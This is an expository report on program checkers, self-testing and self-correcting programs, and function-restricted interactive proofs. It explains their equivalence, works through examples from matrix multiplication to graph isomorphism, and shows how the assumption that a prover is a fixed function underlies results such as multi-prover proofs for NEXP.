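# Function-restricted interactive proofs and the fixed-solver assumption in program checking

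## What are program checkers, self-correcting programs and interactive proofs?

Program checking is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies how to tell whether an untrusted program has answered a particular question correctly. A program checker is a second, simpler program that decides this with a known probability of error, usually by running the untrusted program on further inputs and comparing the answers. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) introduced the idea and tied it to interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrustworthy prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. A yes-or-no problem has a checker exactly when the problem and its complement (the same problem with yes and no exchanged) both have "function-restricted" interactive proofs, in which the prover must answer as a fixed function would, giving the same reply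 to the same question whatever came before. An ordinary subroutine meets that condition automatically, but a program that keeps a record of earlier questions may not.

The theory addresses the problem of a user who has a fast program, perhaps for multiplying large matrices or for the arithmetic behind encryption, but no particular reason to trust it. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, describes the usual remedies and their faults. A formal proof of correctness is nearly always far more complex than the program, and it doesn't cover the compiler or the hardware. Spot tests can't cover a huge or infinite domain, so they probably miss the input the user cares about. Comparing the program with a second one helps little if both programmers made the same mistake, which they often do.

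Blum proposed checking each answer as it arrives instead of certifying the whole program. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, list three advantages for the user. The check covers software, hardware and operating system together, it certifies individual computations, and the same checker works for any later program for the same problem. However, checking requires extra computation on every run.

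### The definition of a checker

Kompella and Adleman reproduce Blum's original definition. Let π be a computational problem and π(x) the right output on input x. A checker C for π receives an input I and a positive integer k, the confidence parameter. It tosses coins, and it may run the program P on any inputs it selects. For every program P that halts on all inputs, every I and every k, two conditions must hold:

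1. If P(x) = π(x) for every input x, then C outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.
2. If P(I) ≠ π(I), then C outputs BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.

The probability is taken over the checker's own random coin flips. The definition contains no assumption about which bugs are common or which inputs are typical, and with k = 20 the chance of a wrong verdict is below one in a million, whatever the program.

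Neither condition covers a program that is right on I but wrong on some other input. Arora and Barak (2007), in the standard textbook *Computational Complexity*, note that the checker's output carries no guarantee in this case. The gap is less harmful than it seems, because either verdict would be true. CORRECT applies only to the program's answer on I, which is why Arora and Barak think "instance checking" might be the better name. BUGGY means that the program has a fault somewhere, but its answer on I may still be right.

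The definition so far also allows a useless checker that runs a correct program for π and compares the outputs. Anyone who had such a program would not need the untrusted one. Kompella and Adleman therefore require the checker to take much less time than solving the problem, not counting the runs of P. Complexity theorists usually require instead that the checker run in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. For problems that nobody knows how to solve in polynomial time, this requirement also rules out the trivial checker.

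### A check that needs no further answers

In the late 1970s, before program checkers were defined, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a neat way to check a matrix product. A program receives two n × n matrices A and B and returns a matrix C, supposedly equal to AB. The user picks a vector r by setting each of its n entries to 0 or 1 with an independent coin toss, computes A(Br) and Cr, and accepts if the two vectors agree.

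If C = AB, then A(Br) and Cr always agree. If C is wrong, the matrix D = AB − C has some nonzero entry D_ij, and the test misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero. Entry i of Dr equals D_ij·r_j + s, where s depends only on the other entries of r. The coin tosses are independent, so we can treat the toss for r_j as the last one, made after s is fixed. Entry i is then s if r_j = 0 and s + D_ij if r_j = 1. These two values differ, so at most one of them is zero, and the test detects the error with probability at least 1/2. With k independent vectors, a wrong C passes every test with probability at most 1/2^k.

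A small example shows that the bound is tight. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the program returns 51 in place of 50, the check misses the error with the vectors (0, 0) and (1, 0) and catches it with (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are exactly half of the four vectors.

Each round takes three matrix-vector multiplications, or about 3n² steps, while computing the product by the schoolbook method takes roughly n³. For n = 1,000, twenty rounds take about 60 million steps, compared with a billion for computing the product.

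The argument holds however the program works. The program could be random, it could remember every matrix it had ever processed, or an enemy could be typing its output by hand. The argument requires only that C is fixed before the user tosses the first coin and that the program is not used again after that. The check also closes the gap in Blum's definition, since a correct C always passes, even if the program is wrong on other inputs.

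### Checks that run the program again

Most checkers need further answers from the program. Kompella and Adleman's own checker is for modular exponentiation, the computation of a^b mod m (the remainder when a^b is divided by m). Both RSA encryption and the Diffie–Hellman key exchange rely on this operation. The checker uses the identity a^b · a^f = a^(b+f). Suppose, for simplicity, that m is prime and the program has returned some value for a^b. The checker picks a random exponent f from a large range, runs the program again for a^f and for a^(b+f), and tests whether the product of the first two answers equals the third modulo m.

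If the value for a^b is wrong and the two new answers are right, the test must fail, because a^f can be cancelled from both sides modulo a prime. So a wrong value passes only when at least one of the new answers is also wrong. That is unlikely if the program is right on most exponents, which in Kompella and Adleman's sketch means five in six. The checker can't assume this, so it first tests the program. It checks very short exponents directly, then repeatedly doubles the length, using the program's answers on the shorter exponents to check its answers on the longer ones. The number of program runs grows only as log log b, while the fastest known way to compute the power takes about log b multiplications. For a 2,048-bit exponent, those figures are 11 and 2,048, not counting constant factors and the repetitions needed for confidence.

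Unlike Freivalds' check, this one depends on the program's behaviour. The first stage measures how often the program errs, and the second stage relies on that measurement when it treats the answers at f and b + f as probably right. This is sound if the program computes the same function in both stages. A program that stored its earlier outputs could return, for a^(b+f), the product of the values it had already given for a^b and a^f, and the identity would then hold even if its value for a^b were wrong.

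### Self-testers, self-correctors and random self-reductions

When a checker outputs BUGGY, the user gets a warning but no answer. In 1990, Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that, for many numerical functions, a program that is right on most inputs can be used to compute the right answer on every input. The journal version of their paper appeared in 1993. Warmbrand's guide gives their two definitions. Here, error(P) is the probability that P(x) ≠ f(x) for a random input x, and β is the failure probability that the user will tolerate.

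- A self-tester has two thresholds, ε₁ < ε₂. It outputs PASS with probability at least 1 − β if error(P) ≤ ε₁, and FAIL with probability at least 1 − β if error(P) ≥ ε₂. In between it may output either.
- A self-corrector has one threshold, ε. If error(P) ≤ ε, then for every input x it outputs f(x) with probability at least 1 − β.

The tester and the corrector work as a pair when ε₂ ≤ ε, because a program with too many errors for the corrector to handle will then almost certainly fail the test. The second definition requires the corrector to work for every input, so it recovers the right value even if the program is always wrong on the input the user needs.

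This is possible because f is random-self-reducible. Informally, as Feigenbaum et al. put it, this means that evaluating f at any given input can be reduced, in polynomial time, to evaluating it at one or more random inputs. Multiplication modulo R is an example. Suppose the inputs x and y lie between 0 and R·2ⁿ − 1, where n sets their maximum length. We pick x₁ at random from this range and set x₂ = x − x₁, wrapping around at the end of the range, and we split y into y₁ and y₂ in the same way. Then x·y equals x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ + x₂y₂ modulo R, because wrapping around only adds multiples of R. Each of the four pairs is uniformly random and carries no information about x and y on its own, but the four together reveal both inputs, since adding the parts recovers x and y.

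The corrector runs the program on the four pairs and adds up the answers. If the program errs on at most 1/16 of all pairs, each answer is wrong with probability at most 1/16, and all four are right with probability at least 3/4. The corrector repeats this with fresh splits and outputs the most common total. Warmbrand's version uses 12 ln(1/β) rounds, where β is the allowed probability of failure. For a failure probability of one in a thousand, it needs 83 rounds, or 332 runs of the program, to compute a single product.

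The matching tester has ε₁ = 1/864 and ε₂ = 1/16, and it never needs to multiply. The first test picks random x₁, x₂ and y and checks whether the program's answers for x₁·y and x₂·y add up to its answer for (x₁ + x₂)·y. The program fails if they don't in more than one round in 144. A program that always outputs 0 would pass every round, so a second test picks a random z and checks whether the answer for (z + 1)·y exceeds the answer for z·y by y, which is almost never true of the all-zero program. With β at one in a thousand, the two tests together take about 29,000 runs of the program. That is a lot for one product, but the user only has to test the program once and can then correct as many answers as needed, provided that the program still computes the same function as when it was tested.

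### Interactive proofs

Interactive proofs have a separate origin. László Babai, and independently Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, introduced them in 1985 as a generalisation of written mathematical proof. They concern decision problems, which have yes-or-no answers. One example is whether two graphs (sets of points with lines between some of them) differ in more than the names of their points. The complement of this problem is whether the two graphs are the same up to renaming.

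In an interactive proof a verifier, who can toss coins but has only polynomial time, exchanges messages with a prover of unlimited computing power, and in the end accepts or rejects. Arora and Barak give the two conditions:

- Completeness: if the answer is yes, some prover makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the answer is no, then whatever the prover does, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3.

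The exact fractions are a convention, because the verifier can repeat the whole exchange m times and take the majority answer, which shrinks the error exponentially in m. The coin tosses are essential, because Arora and Barak show that without them the verifier gains nothing from the conversation that it couldn't get from a written certificate.

Arora and Barak give the graph question above as one example of a proof that does use coins. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, renames its points at random, and sends the result, H, to the prover, who must say which graph H came from. If the graphs really differ, a prover with unlimited power can always tell. If they are the same up to renaming, H gives no clue to which graph was picked, so no prover can be right with probability better than 1/2. Twenty right replies in a row are therefore strong evidence that the graphs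 differ, which the verifier has no known way to determine alone. Arora and Barak turn this exchange into a checker by replacing the prover with a program that supposedly decides the graph question.

How much such proofs can establish depends on the kind of prover, and complexity theorists express the answers with a scale of problem classes:

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
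- NP contains those whose yes answers have a short certificate that an algorithm can verify in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains those that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- EXP contains those that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, 2^p(n) steps for inputs of length n and some polynomial p.
- NEXP contains those whose yes answers have a certificate, possibly of exponential length, that an algorithm can verify in exponential time.

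Each class contains the one before it. NP and NEXP are known to differ, but nobody has proved that P and PSPACE do.

The two lines of research soon met. Arora and Barak credit program checking with triggering the discovery of an interactive proof for the permanent, a matrix function notoriously hard to compute. That discovery led to the 1990 theorem that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE. In 1991 Richard Lipton published related work on testing and correcting programs. By the time Blum and Kannan published the journal version of their paper in 1995, under the same title, the ideas had spread well beyond software.

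### The assumption inside "program P"

In this report, *solver* means the untrusted party, whether it is a program, a prover or, in later applications, an AI model. *Verifier* means the trusted party that asks the questions, including any checker.

In an ordinary interactive proof, each of the prover's messages may depend on everything that has passed between the two sides so far. A program in Blum's definition must instead give the same answer whenever it gets the same input. Neither of the two conditions states this restriction, but the notation implies it, because "P(I)" stands for a single value no matter when the program is run on I or what it was asked before. The checker is an *oracle machine*, and in complexity theory an oracle is a fixed table of answers that an algorithm can consult at any entry. Babai, Fortnow and Lund explain in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover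 Interactive Protocols* that an oracle must be set ahead of time, while a prover can make later answers depend on earlier questions.

The *fixed-solver assumption* is that each answer depends only on the current question, by a rule fixed before the verifier draws its random bits. This rules out memory of earlier questions, clocks, and any effect of the order of questions. It also rules out a programmer who patches the code after seeing the checker's questions. The phrase "for all programs P" therefore covers only programs that act as fixed tables of answers, but it covers every such table, including one designed by an adversary who fully knows the checker's method.

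The fixed-solver assumption fairly described a subroutine of 1989, which started afresh on each call with only its input as data. Even then, a program could violate the assumption by storing results between calls or reading the time of day. Solvers can also violate it to different degrees. A *memoryless solver* may give random answers, so P(x) is a probability distribution instead of a single value, but it carries nothing over from one question to the next. An *adaptive solver* may let its answer depend on earlier questions and answers, so it can do whatever an ordinary prover can.

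Blum and Kannan stated the restriction explicitly for interactive proofs. As Babai and colleagues report the definition, the honest prover in a function-restricted interactive proof must compute the problem in question, and any prover, honest or not, must be a function from the problem's inputs to the answers YES and NO.

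## Why are program checkers and function-restricted interactive proofs equivalent?

A program checker tests an answer that a program has given, while a function-restricted interactive proof tests whether a prover can support a claim. The two are equivalent because a program's answer is itself a claim, and the same program can act as its prover. The proof of equivalence takes only a few lines, but it depends on exactly what the definition allows honest and dishonest provers to do.

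Let π be a decision problem, and let π(x) be the right answer, YES or NO, on input x. With the error probabilities written out, a function-restricted interactive proof for π, as Blum and Kannan defined it, is a randomised polynomial-time verifier V that may ask the prover only about inputs to π, gets YES or NO each time, and meets two conditions:

- Completeness: if π(x) = YES and the prover answers every question q with π(q), then V accepts x with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.
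- Soundness: if π(x) = NO and the prover answers every question q with F(q), where F is any function from inputs to {YES, NO}, then V accepts x with probability at most 1/2^k.

As with a checker, k is the confidence parameter.

### How the restrictions change what a proof can do

Restricting the honest prover makes completeness harder to achieve. In an ordinary interactive proof, the honest prover can help in any way, for instance by factoring a number or sending a certificate. Here it can only answer further instances of the problem. Bellare and Goldwasser (1992), in *The Complexity of Decision versus Search*, study this restriction while leaving dishonest provers unrestricted. They call an interactive proof "competitive" if the honest prover runs in polynomial time with an oracle for the problem.

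One example comes from number theory. A number x is a quadratic residue modulo N if it leaves the same remainder as some square y², where x and y share no factor with N. Modulo 15, the residues are 1 and 4, and 2 is a non-residue. To check that x is a non-residue, the verifier picks a random r that shares no factor with N and tosses a hidden coin to decide whether to send the prover r² or x·r² modulo N. The prover must say which it received. With N = 15 and x = 2, r² is always 1 or 4, while 2r² is always 2 or 8, so a prover that can recognise residues always answers correctly. If x were a residue, such as 4, both messages would be 1 or 4 equally often, and the prover could only guess.

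The prover could prove the opposite claim, that x is a residue, by revealing y. But this and every other interactive proof of the claim that Bellare and Goldwasser knew of requires the prover to factor N, and nobody knew how to do that from answers about which numbers are residues. They found a competitive proof only for special N, such as products of a constant number of primes. They also show that some problems in NP have no competitive proof, assuming that at least one problem whose certificates can be verified in double-exponential time can't be solved in that time by a randomised algorithm.

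The restriction on dishonest provers makes soundness easier to achieve. Suppose a prover claims that three colours are enough to colour the points of a graph so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The claim is false for a graph of four points with a line between every two. The verifier picks one of the six lines at random and asks for the colours of its two ends, one after the other. A prover who answers from a fixed table must give two of the four points the same colour, so the verifier catches the error with probability at least 1/6 in each round. After 76 rounds, the chance of missing it is below one in a million. A prover who remembers the previous question can avoid being caught by answering "red" and then "blue" every time.

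With four points, the verifier could instead ask for every colour and write the answers down, but it couldn't do this for a table of exponential size. The example also isn't fully function-restricted, because its honest prover names colours instead of deciding whether graphs are colourable. It shows only how much a verifier gains when a dishonest prover can't adapt.

Every competitive proof can serve as a function-restricted one. An honest competitive prover does some polynomial-time work between its questions to the oracle. The verifier can do that work instead, leaving the prover only to decide instances of π. If a dishonest function answers those questions wrongly, that function combined with the verifier's extra work is a dishonest prover for the original proof, so the original soundness condition covers it.

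### From two proofs to a checker

Babai and colleagues state the equivalence in both directions. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*, state only that proofs for a problem and its complement give a checker. Bellare and Goldwasser credit Blum and Kannan with the converse, that every problem with a checker has a function-restricted proof.

Both directions of the equivalence use the fixed-solver assumption, which Mori and Itoh state explicitly in *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers* as the assumption that every program is "static". The label *(fixed solver)* marks each step below that relies on it.

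Let V_YES be a function-restricted proof for π, and let V_NO be one for its complement. Given a program P and an input x, the checker works as follows:

1. Run P on x.
2. If P(x) = YES, run V_YES on x with P as the prover. If P(x) = NO, run V_NO on x with P as the prover, but swap YES and NO in P's replies, because an honest prover for the complement gives the opposite answers.
3. Output CORRECT if the verifier accepts and BUGGY if it rejects.

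Suppose first that P is right on every input. Then the claim the verifier tests is true, and P answers every question as the honest prover would. By completeness, the checker outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k. This step needs the honest prover to be restricted to deciding instances of π, because that is all a correct program for π can do. It doesn't need the fixed-solver assumption, since a solver that is always right is automatically a fixed function.

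Now suppose that P(x) ≠ π(x). The claim is false, so the checker should output BUGGY. By the fixed-solver assumption, P is a function from inputs to YES and NO that is determined before the verifier tosses its first coin. The verifier is sound against every such function, so it accepts with probability at most 1/2^k. If V_YES or V_NO is also sound against ordinary provers, that branch of the checker works without the assumption.

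The fixed-solver assumption is also needed if the original proofs have a larger error, such as 1/3. The checker then takes the majority verdict of m runs, which reduces the error to at most e^(−m/18) by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random variables. With 249 runs, the error is below one in a million. But each run's error is at most 1/3 only if P answers as a fixed function throughout that run *(fixed solver)*.

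If the solver is memoryless but its answers may be random, the checker needs only a small change. It stores each answer and never asks the same question twice. We can then treat the solver as if it had chosen a complete table of answers at random in advance. The soundness bound holds for each possible table, so it also holds on average. Arora and Barak note that a similar averaging argument shows why random choices don't help the prover in an ordinary interactive proof. The argument fails for a solver with memory, because its later answers can depend on earlier questions.

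### From a checker to two proofs

For the converse, let C be a program checker for π. The verifier for π does the following on input x:

1. Ask the prover about x, and reject if the answer is NO.
2. Run C on x, and pass C's questions to the prover as if the prover were the program.
3. Accept if C outputs CORRECT, and reject if it outputs BUGGY.

If π(x) = YES and the prover is honest, the prover answers YES to the opening question and then acts as a program that is correct on every input. C therefore outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k, so the interactive proof is complete. C queries its program only on instances of π, so the honest prover only has to decide π.

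If π(x) = NO, let F be the function that the dishonest prover computes *(fixed solver)*. If F(x) = NO, the verifier rejects at once. If F(x) = YES, then F is a program that is wrong on x, so by the definition of a checker, C outputs BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k. This argument also requires C to get the same value of F(x) as the verifier got in step 1 *(fixed solver)*.

A prover with memory can exploit that last step. C has to query x, since otherwise it couldn't distinguish a correct program from one that differs only at x. Suppose the correct answer for x is NO. The prover answers YES to the opening question and then answers every later question correctly, including the one about x, so C almost certainly outputs CORRECT. That output confirms the answer NO, but the verifier treats it as support for YES and accepts a false claim.

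The verifier can prevent this trick by storing the opening answer and giving it to C whenever C queries x. But the prover can still choose its answers to new queries based on earlier ones. Its answers would then fit some function, but that function might not have been fixed before the coins were tossed, as C's guarantee requires.

The same checker C also gives an interactive proof for the complement of π, with the answers exchanged. The verifier rejects if the prover's answer on x means YES for π. Otherwise, it runs C and accepts if C outputs CORRECT.

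### Why the complement needs its own proof

A program can be wrong by answering YES or by answering NO, but a proof for π supports only YES answers. Suppose the program answers NO on x, and the checker runs V_YES with the program as the prover. If V_YES accepts, x is almost certainly a YES instance, so the program is wrong. If V_YES rejects, either x is a NO instance, or the program wrongly answered NO on x and then gave V_YES further wrong answers that made it reject.

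Boolean satisfiability shows how different the two cases can be. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. If a program answers YES, we can set the first variable to true and ask the program whether the simplified formula is satisfiable. We keep that value if it answers YES and switch to false otherwise. Repeating this for each variable takes 100 further questions for a formula with 100 variables, and gives a complete assignment that we can test ourselves. A correct program always passes this test, and no program can produce a satisfying assignment for an unsatisfiable formula.

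No such certificate is available when the program answers NO. The checker could catch a program that always answers NO by running it on a formula it knows is satisfiable, but a program that errs only on x and closely related formulas is much harder to catch. Bellare and Goldwasser note that all known interactive proofs that a formula is unsatisfiable require the prover to do more than decide satisfiability. In Arora and Barak's example, the honest prover must add up exponentially many terms. Babai and colleagues leave open whether NP-complete problems (the hardest problems in NP, including satisfiability) have checkers.

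A problem has a checker if both it and its complement have interactive proofs whose provers need only an oracle for that problem. The textbook by Arora and Barak, which uses graph isomorphism as its example, omits the condition on the complement. Graph isomorphism meets that condition, but the textbook's rule, taken literally, is too strong. Satisfiability has such a proof, by the procedure above, so the rule would imply that satisfiability has a checker, which Babai and colleagues left as an open question.

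### Why the verdict is only about x

The theorem also explains why Blum's definition allows the checker to give either answer when P is right on x but wrong on some other input. In that case, the verifier is testing a true claim with a dishonest prover. Completeness applies only to honest provers and soundness only to false claims, so the verifier may accept or reject.

No checker for a hard problem π can offer the stronger guarantee of outputting CORRECT whenever P(x) is right, even if P is wrong on other inputs. If P answered YES to every input, such a checker would have to output CORRECT when π(x) = YES and BUGGY when π(x) = NO, so it would solve π in randomised polynomial time without the untrusted program. Freivalds' matrix check achieves this guarantee without contradiction because matrix multiplication is already solvable in polynomial time.

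It is equally impractical to require the checker to output BUGGY whenever P has an error anywhere. P might be wrong on just one 100-bit input. If its other answers give no clue to which input that is, a checker that queries P a million times finds the error with probability below 1 in 10^24.

A user who wants to know about other inputs can run the checker on a random sample of them. If a program errs on 1% of inputs, for example, a random sample of 459 includes at least one error with probability above 99%, and the checker then almost certainly finds it. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld used this idea, and Mori and Itoh report the result that every function with a checker also has a self-tester with thresholds 0 and ε₂, for any positive ε₂ and any distribution that we can sample efficiently. However, only a program with no errors is guaranteed to pass such a tester.

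A checker also does not always provide a way to repair wrong answers. Mori and Itoh prove this assuming that one-way permutations exist. A one-way permutation g rearranges the n-bit strings and is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The input to their problem is three n-bit strings, y, p and z. The answer is YES if z is all zeros and g⁻¹(y) has a 1 in an odd number of the positions where p has a 1.

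This problem has a simple checker. If z isn't all zeros, the right answer is NO, and the checker needs no further questions. Otherwise it asks n questions with the same y, each time using a p that has a single 1 in a different position. The answers should be the bits of g⁻¹(y). The checker applies g to the resulting string and outputs BUGGY if the result isn't y. If the result is y, the checker computes the right answer and compares it with the program's.

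A self-corrector would have to work with a much less helpful program, such as one that answers YES when z is all zeros and NO otherwise. This program errs on fewer than one input in 2^n, because nearly every z contains a 1, but its answers contain no information about g⁻¹(y). If a corrector could recover the right answers from this program, it alone could invert g, which the assumption rules out. The checker avoids this problem because it can reject a program whose answers don't help it.

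### The graph isomorphism checker

Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one can turn it into the other. Let P be a program that supposedly decides whether two graphs are isomorphic, and let G₁ and G₂ be graphs with n points each. The checker follows the theorem's construction, with one proof for YES answers and another for NO answers.

If P answers YES, the checker uses further questions to extract an isomorphism, which is a renaming that turns G₁ into G₂. Arora and Barak leave the details as an exercise. One method is to mark points and see whether the graphs still match:

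1. Attach n new points to point 1 of G₁, each by a single line, and attach n new points in the same way to some point v of G₂.
2. Ask P whether the enlarged graphs are isomorphic. An original point has at most n − 1 lines, so any isomorphism must match the two marked points. If P answers NO, move the mark in G₂ to another point and ask again. If P answers NO for every v, output BUGGY.
3. Once P answers YES, keep both marks and go on to point 2 of G₁ with 2n new points, then to point 3 with 3n, and so on. The numbers of lines at differently marked points can never coincide, so each mark can match only its counterpart.
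4. When every point has a partner, test directly whether the renaming carries lines to lines and gaps to gaps. Output CORRECT if it does and BUGGY if it doesn't.

For example, suppose G₁ has the lines 1–2 and 2–3, and G₂ has the lines 1–3 and 3–2. Both are paths of three points, but the middle point is 2 in G₁ and 3 in G₂. A correct program accepts matching point 1 with point 1, since both are ends. It then rejects matching point 2 with point 2, because only one of them is in the middle, and accepts matching point 2 with point 3. This leaves point 3 to match with point 2. The checker confirms that the line 1–2 becomes 1–3, the line 2–3 becomes 3–2, and the missing line 1–3 becomes 1–2, which is also missing from G₂.

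For graphs of 100 points, this takes at most 5,050 further questions and a final comparison of 4,950 pairs of points. The marks enlarge the graphs to as many as about half a million points, but the size is still polynomial in n. This branch uses no random bits, and a correct program always passes. If the graphs aren't isomorphic, every renaming fails the final comparison, so the checker always catches a wrong YES.

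If P answers NO, the checker adapts the interactive proof in which the prover had to say which graph a shuffled copy came from. P only decides whether two graphs are isomorphic, so the checker must rephrase the question in that form. In each round, it picks G₁ or G₂ with a hidden coin flip, shuffles that graph to get H, and asks P whether G₁ and H are isomorphic. The expected reply is YES if H came from G₁ and NO if it came from G₂. The checker outputs BUGGY after any other reply, and CORRECT if all k replies are as expected. Arora and Barak's version also asks whether G₂ and H are isomorphic, but one question per round is enough.

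If the graphs are not isomorphic, a correct program passes every round. If they are isomorphic, P's original NO was wrong. In that case, as in the interactive proof, H is independent of the coin flip, so P's reply matches the coin with probability exactly 1/2, even if P's replies depend on earlier rounds. A wrong NO therefore passes 20 rounds with probability 1/2^20, or about one in a million.

The same rounds illustrate the gap in the checker's guarantee. Suppose G₁ and G₂ are not isomorphic, and P is a useless program that answers NO to every pair of graphs. P fails the first time H comes from G₁, so over 20 rounds the checker almost certainly outputs BUGGY. That is true of P, even though its answer on G₁ and G₂ is correct.

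## What can be proved when the prover must be a fixed function?

In the three-colouring game described earlier, the verifier catches a prover who answers from a fixed table but not one who adapts. That graph had only four points, so the verifier could also have read the whole table. Suppose instead that the graph has 2^100 points, each named by a string of 100 bits, and that the verifier can run a short program to check whether any two points are joined. Nobody could write out a colouring of this graph, but we can imagine an oracle that holds one, and the verifier could look up any entry. Deciding whether such a graph has a valid colouring is a problem in NEXP, because the certificate, the colouring itself, has exponential length.

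The oracle holds a colouring, while a program that decides colourability outputs only YES or NO for each graph. For a graph of ordinary size, we can use these answers to build a colouring. We add three new points, joined to each other, to stand for red, green and blue. To make point 1 red, we join it to the green and blue points and run the program to check that the enlarged graph is still colourable. If it isn't, we try green and then blue. When a colour works, we keep it and go on to point 2. A graph of 100 points takes at most 300 runs. With 2^100 points the procedure would never finish in practice, and we can't skip ahead to the points we want, because two colours taken from different valid colourings may clash. This gap between holding a certificate and deciding whether one exists limits which problems have checkers.

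### Oracle machines and separated provers

Fortnow and colleagues describe a verifier that consults a fixed table as a probabilistic oracle machine. This is a randomised polynomial-time algorithm M that can look up entries in an oracle. M accepts a problem L if it meets two conditions on every input x of length n:

- If the right answer is YES, some oracle makes M accept x with probability above 1 − 1/2^n.
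- If the right answer is NO, every oracle makes M accept x with probability below 1/2^n.

The conditions are the same as for an interactive proof, except that the prover must fix its answer to every possible question before the verifier tosses any coins. The honest oracle can contain any helpful information, including a different table of answers for each input x.

A problem has a multi-prover interactive proof exactly when some probabilistic oracle machine accepts it. In these proofs, which Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced in 1988, the verifier questions several provers that may agree on a strategy beforehand but can't communicate afterwards. The equivalence holds even though each prover may remember its own conversation, and so need not be a fixed function from single questions to answers.

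An oracle can replace the provers if each question to it contains the number of a prover and every message the verifier has sent that prover so far. A prover's reply can depend on earlier messages, but the full history determines it, so one table can hold the replies of all the provers. No table can make the verifier accept more often than the provers could, because they could agree in advance to answer from that table. To replace an oracle with provers, the verifier compares the answers of several provers, who can't easily depart from a common table without contradicting each other.

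The first half of this argument also works for a single prover, so an oracle can prove anything that an ordinary prover can. The second half fails because there is no other prover whose answers could contradict the first one's.

A function-restricted proof also requires the honest oracle to hold only correct answers to the problem itself. Fortnow and colleagues show as a corollary that a problem L has a function-restricted proof exactly when it has a multi-prover proof in which the honest provers need only answer questions about L. Copies of a correct program for L could therefore serve as all the provers, provided they cannot communicate with each other.

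### Why a fixed table can establish more

The problems with ordinary interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE. Babai and colleagues proved that the problems with multi-prover proofs, and hence those that oracle machines accept, are exactly those in NEXP. They attribute this apparently huge increase in power to the "seemingly slight difference" that an oracle can't adapt, though nobody has proved that PSPACE and NEXP differ. P and NEXP are known to differ, so a polynomial-time verifier can check multi-prover proofs for some problems that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve. Nobody has yet proved this for single-prover proofs.

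The difference comes from how hard it is to calculate a dishonest prover's best chance of success. For an adaptive prover, all possible conversations form a tree. The best reply at each point depends only on the conversation so far, so we can evaluate one branch, keep the result, erase the working and move to the next. This may take exponential time but needs only polynomial memory.

If the prover must be a fixed function, we can't evaluate the branches separately, because the same question may come up on many branches and must get the same answer on all of them. Keeping track of these answers could take exponential memory. Fortnow and colleagues instead guess the prover's whole table of answers. If the verifier runs for n^k steps, the table needs an entry for every question of up to n^k bits, which is 2^(n^k + 1) − 1 entries. An algorithm can then try every sequence of coin tosses and count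 how many lead the verifier to accept. The table is an exponentially long certificate that can be checked in exponential time, so the problem is in NEXP.

This calculation shows that oracle machines can't prove anything outside NEXP. It was harder to show that they can prove everything in it. In a graph with 2^100 points, a colouring might have just one clash, and the verifier would almost never find it by picking lines at random. Babai and colleagues therefore ask for the table in a redundant form, in which changing one original entry changes nearly all the others. They work with logical constraints, but the same method works for colours.

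They treat the original table as a function of s bits and extend it so that each variable can be any whole number from 0 to N − 1. The extension must be *multilinear*, meaning that its values follow a straight line whenever only one variable changes. Each table has exactly one such extension. With two bits, for example, the table with a 1 at (1, 1) and 0 elsewhere extends to x₁·x₂, while the table of zeros extends to 0. The original tables differ at one entry in four, but with N = 100 the extended tables differ wherever x₁ and x₂ are both nonzero, which is about 98% of the entries. More generally, two different multilinear functions of s variables agree on at most a fraction s/N of the entries, or 1% when s = 100 and N = 10,000.

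The verifier then makes two tests:

1. It tests whether the table is close to multilinear. It picks random rows of the table, along which only one variable changes, and checks whether the values at several random points of each row lie on a straight line. A table that passes with good probability must agree with a multilinear function at nearly every entry.
2. It tests whether the colouring has any clashes. It writes the claim as a sum with one squared term for each possible clash, so the sum is zero only if there are none. The sum has exponentially many terms, and an ordinary prover helps the verifier to test it.

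The second test uses a method by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, now usually called the sum-check protocol. As a small example, let h(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂. Its values at the four points where both variables are 0 or 1 add up to 1, but suppose the prover claims they add up to 2.

The verifier first asks for a formula for h(x, 0) + h(x, 1). The true formula is x. But the values of the prover's formula at x = 0 and x = 1 must add up to the claimed 2, so the prover has to give a false formula, such as 2x. The verifier then picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 7. The prover's formula gives 14 at x = 7, so the prover must now defend the false claim that h(7, 0) + h(7, 1) = 14.

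The verifier asks for a formula for h(7, x). The true formula is 7x, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7 rather than the required 14, so the prover must give another false formula, perhaps 14x. The verifier picks a second random number, say 3, where the prover's formula gives 42. It computes h(7, 3) = 21 itself and rejects. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so each time the prover gives a false formula, it matches the true one at the random number with probability at most 1/100. With two random numbers, the verifier misses the false claim with probability at most 2%.

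An adaptive prover gains nothing here, because the verifier computes the final value itself. In the colouring problem, however, h depends on the colouring, so the verifier must look up values in the table for the final step. If an adaptive prover supplied those values, it could wait to see the final test and then choose values that pass it. Babai and colleagues therefore use one oracle and one ordinary prover, and need the fixed-solver assumption only for the oracle.

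They also suggest thinking of the oracle as a very long written proof that the verifier can check quickly. Sanjeev Arora, Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy later applied the idea to NP. As Fortnow and colleagues report the result, every problem in NP has written proofs that a verifier can check by reading a constant number of bits, using a number of coin tosses proportional to log n. A written proof can't change after the verifier chooses which bits to read, so it automatically meets the fixed-solver assumption.

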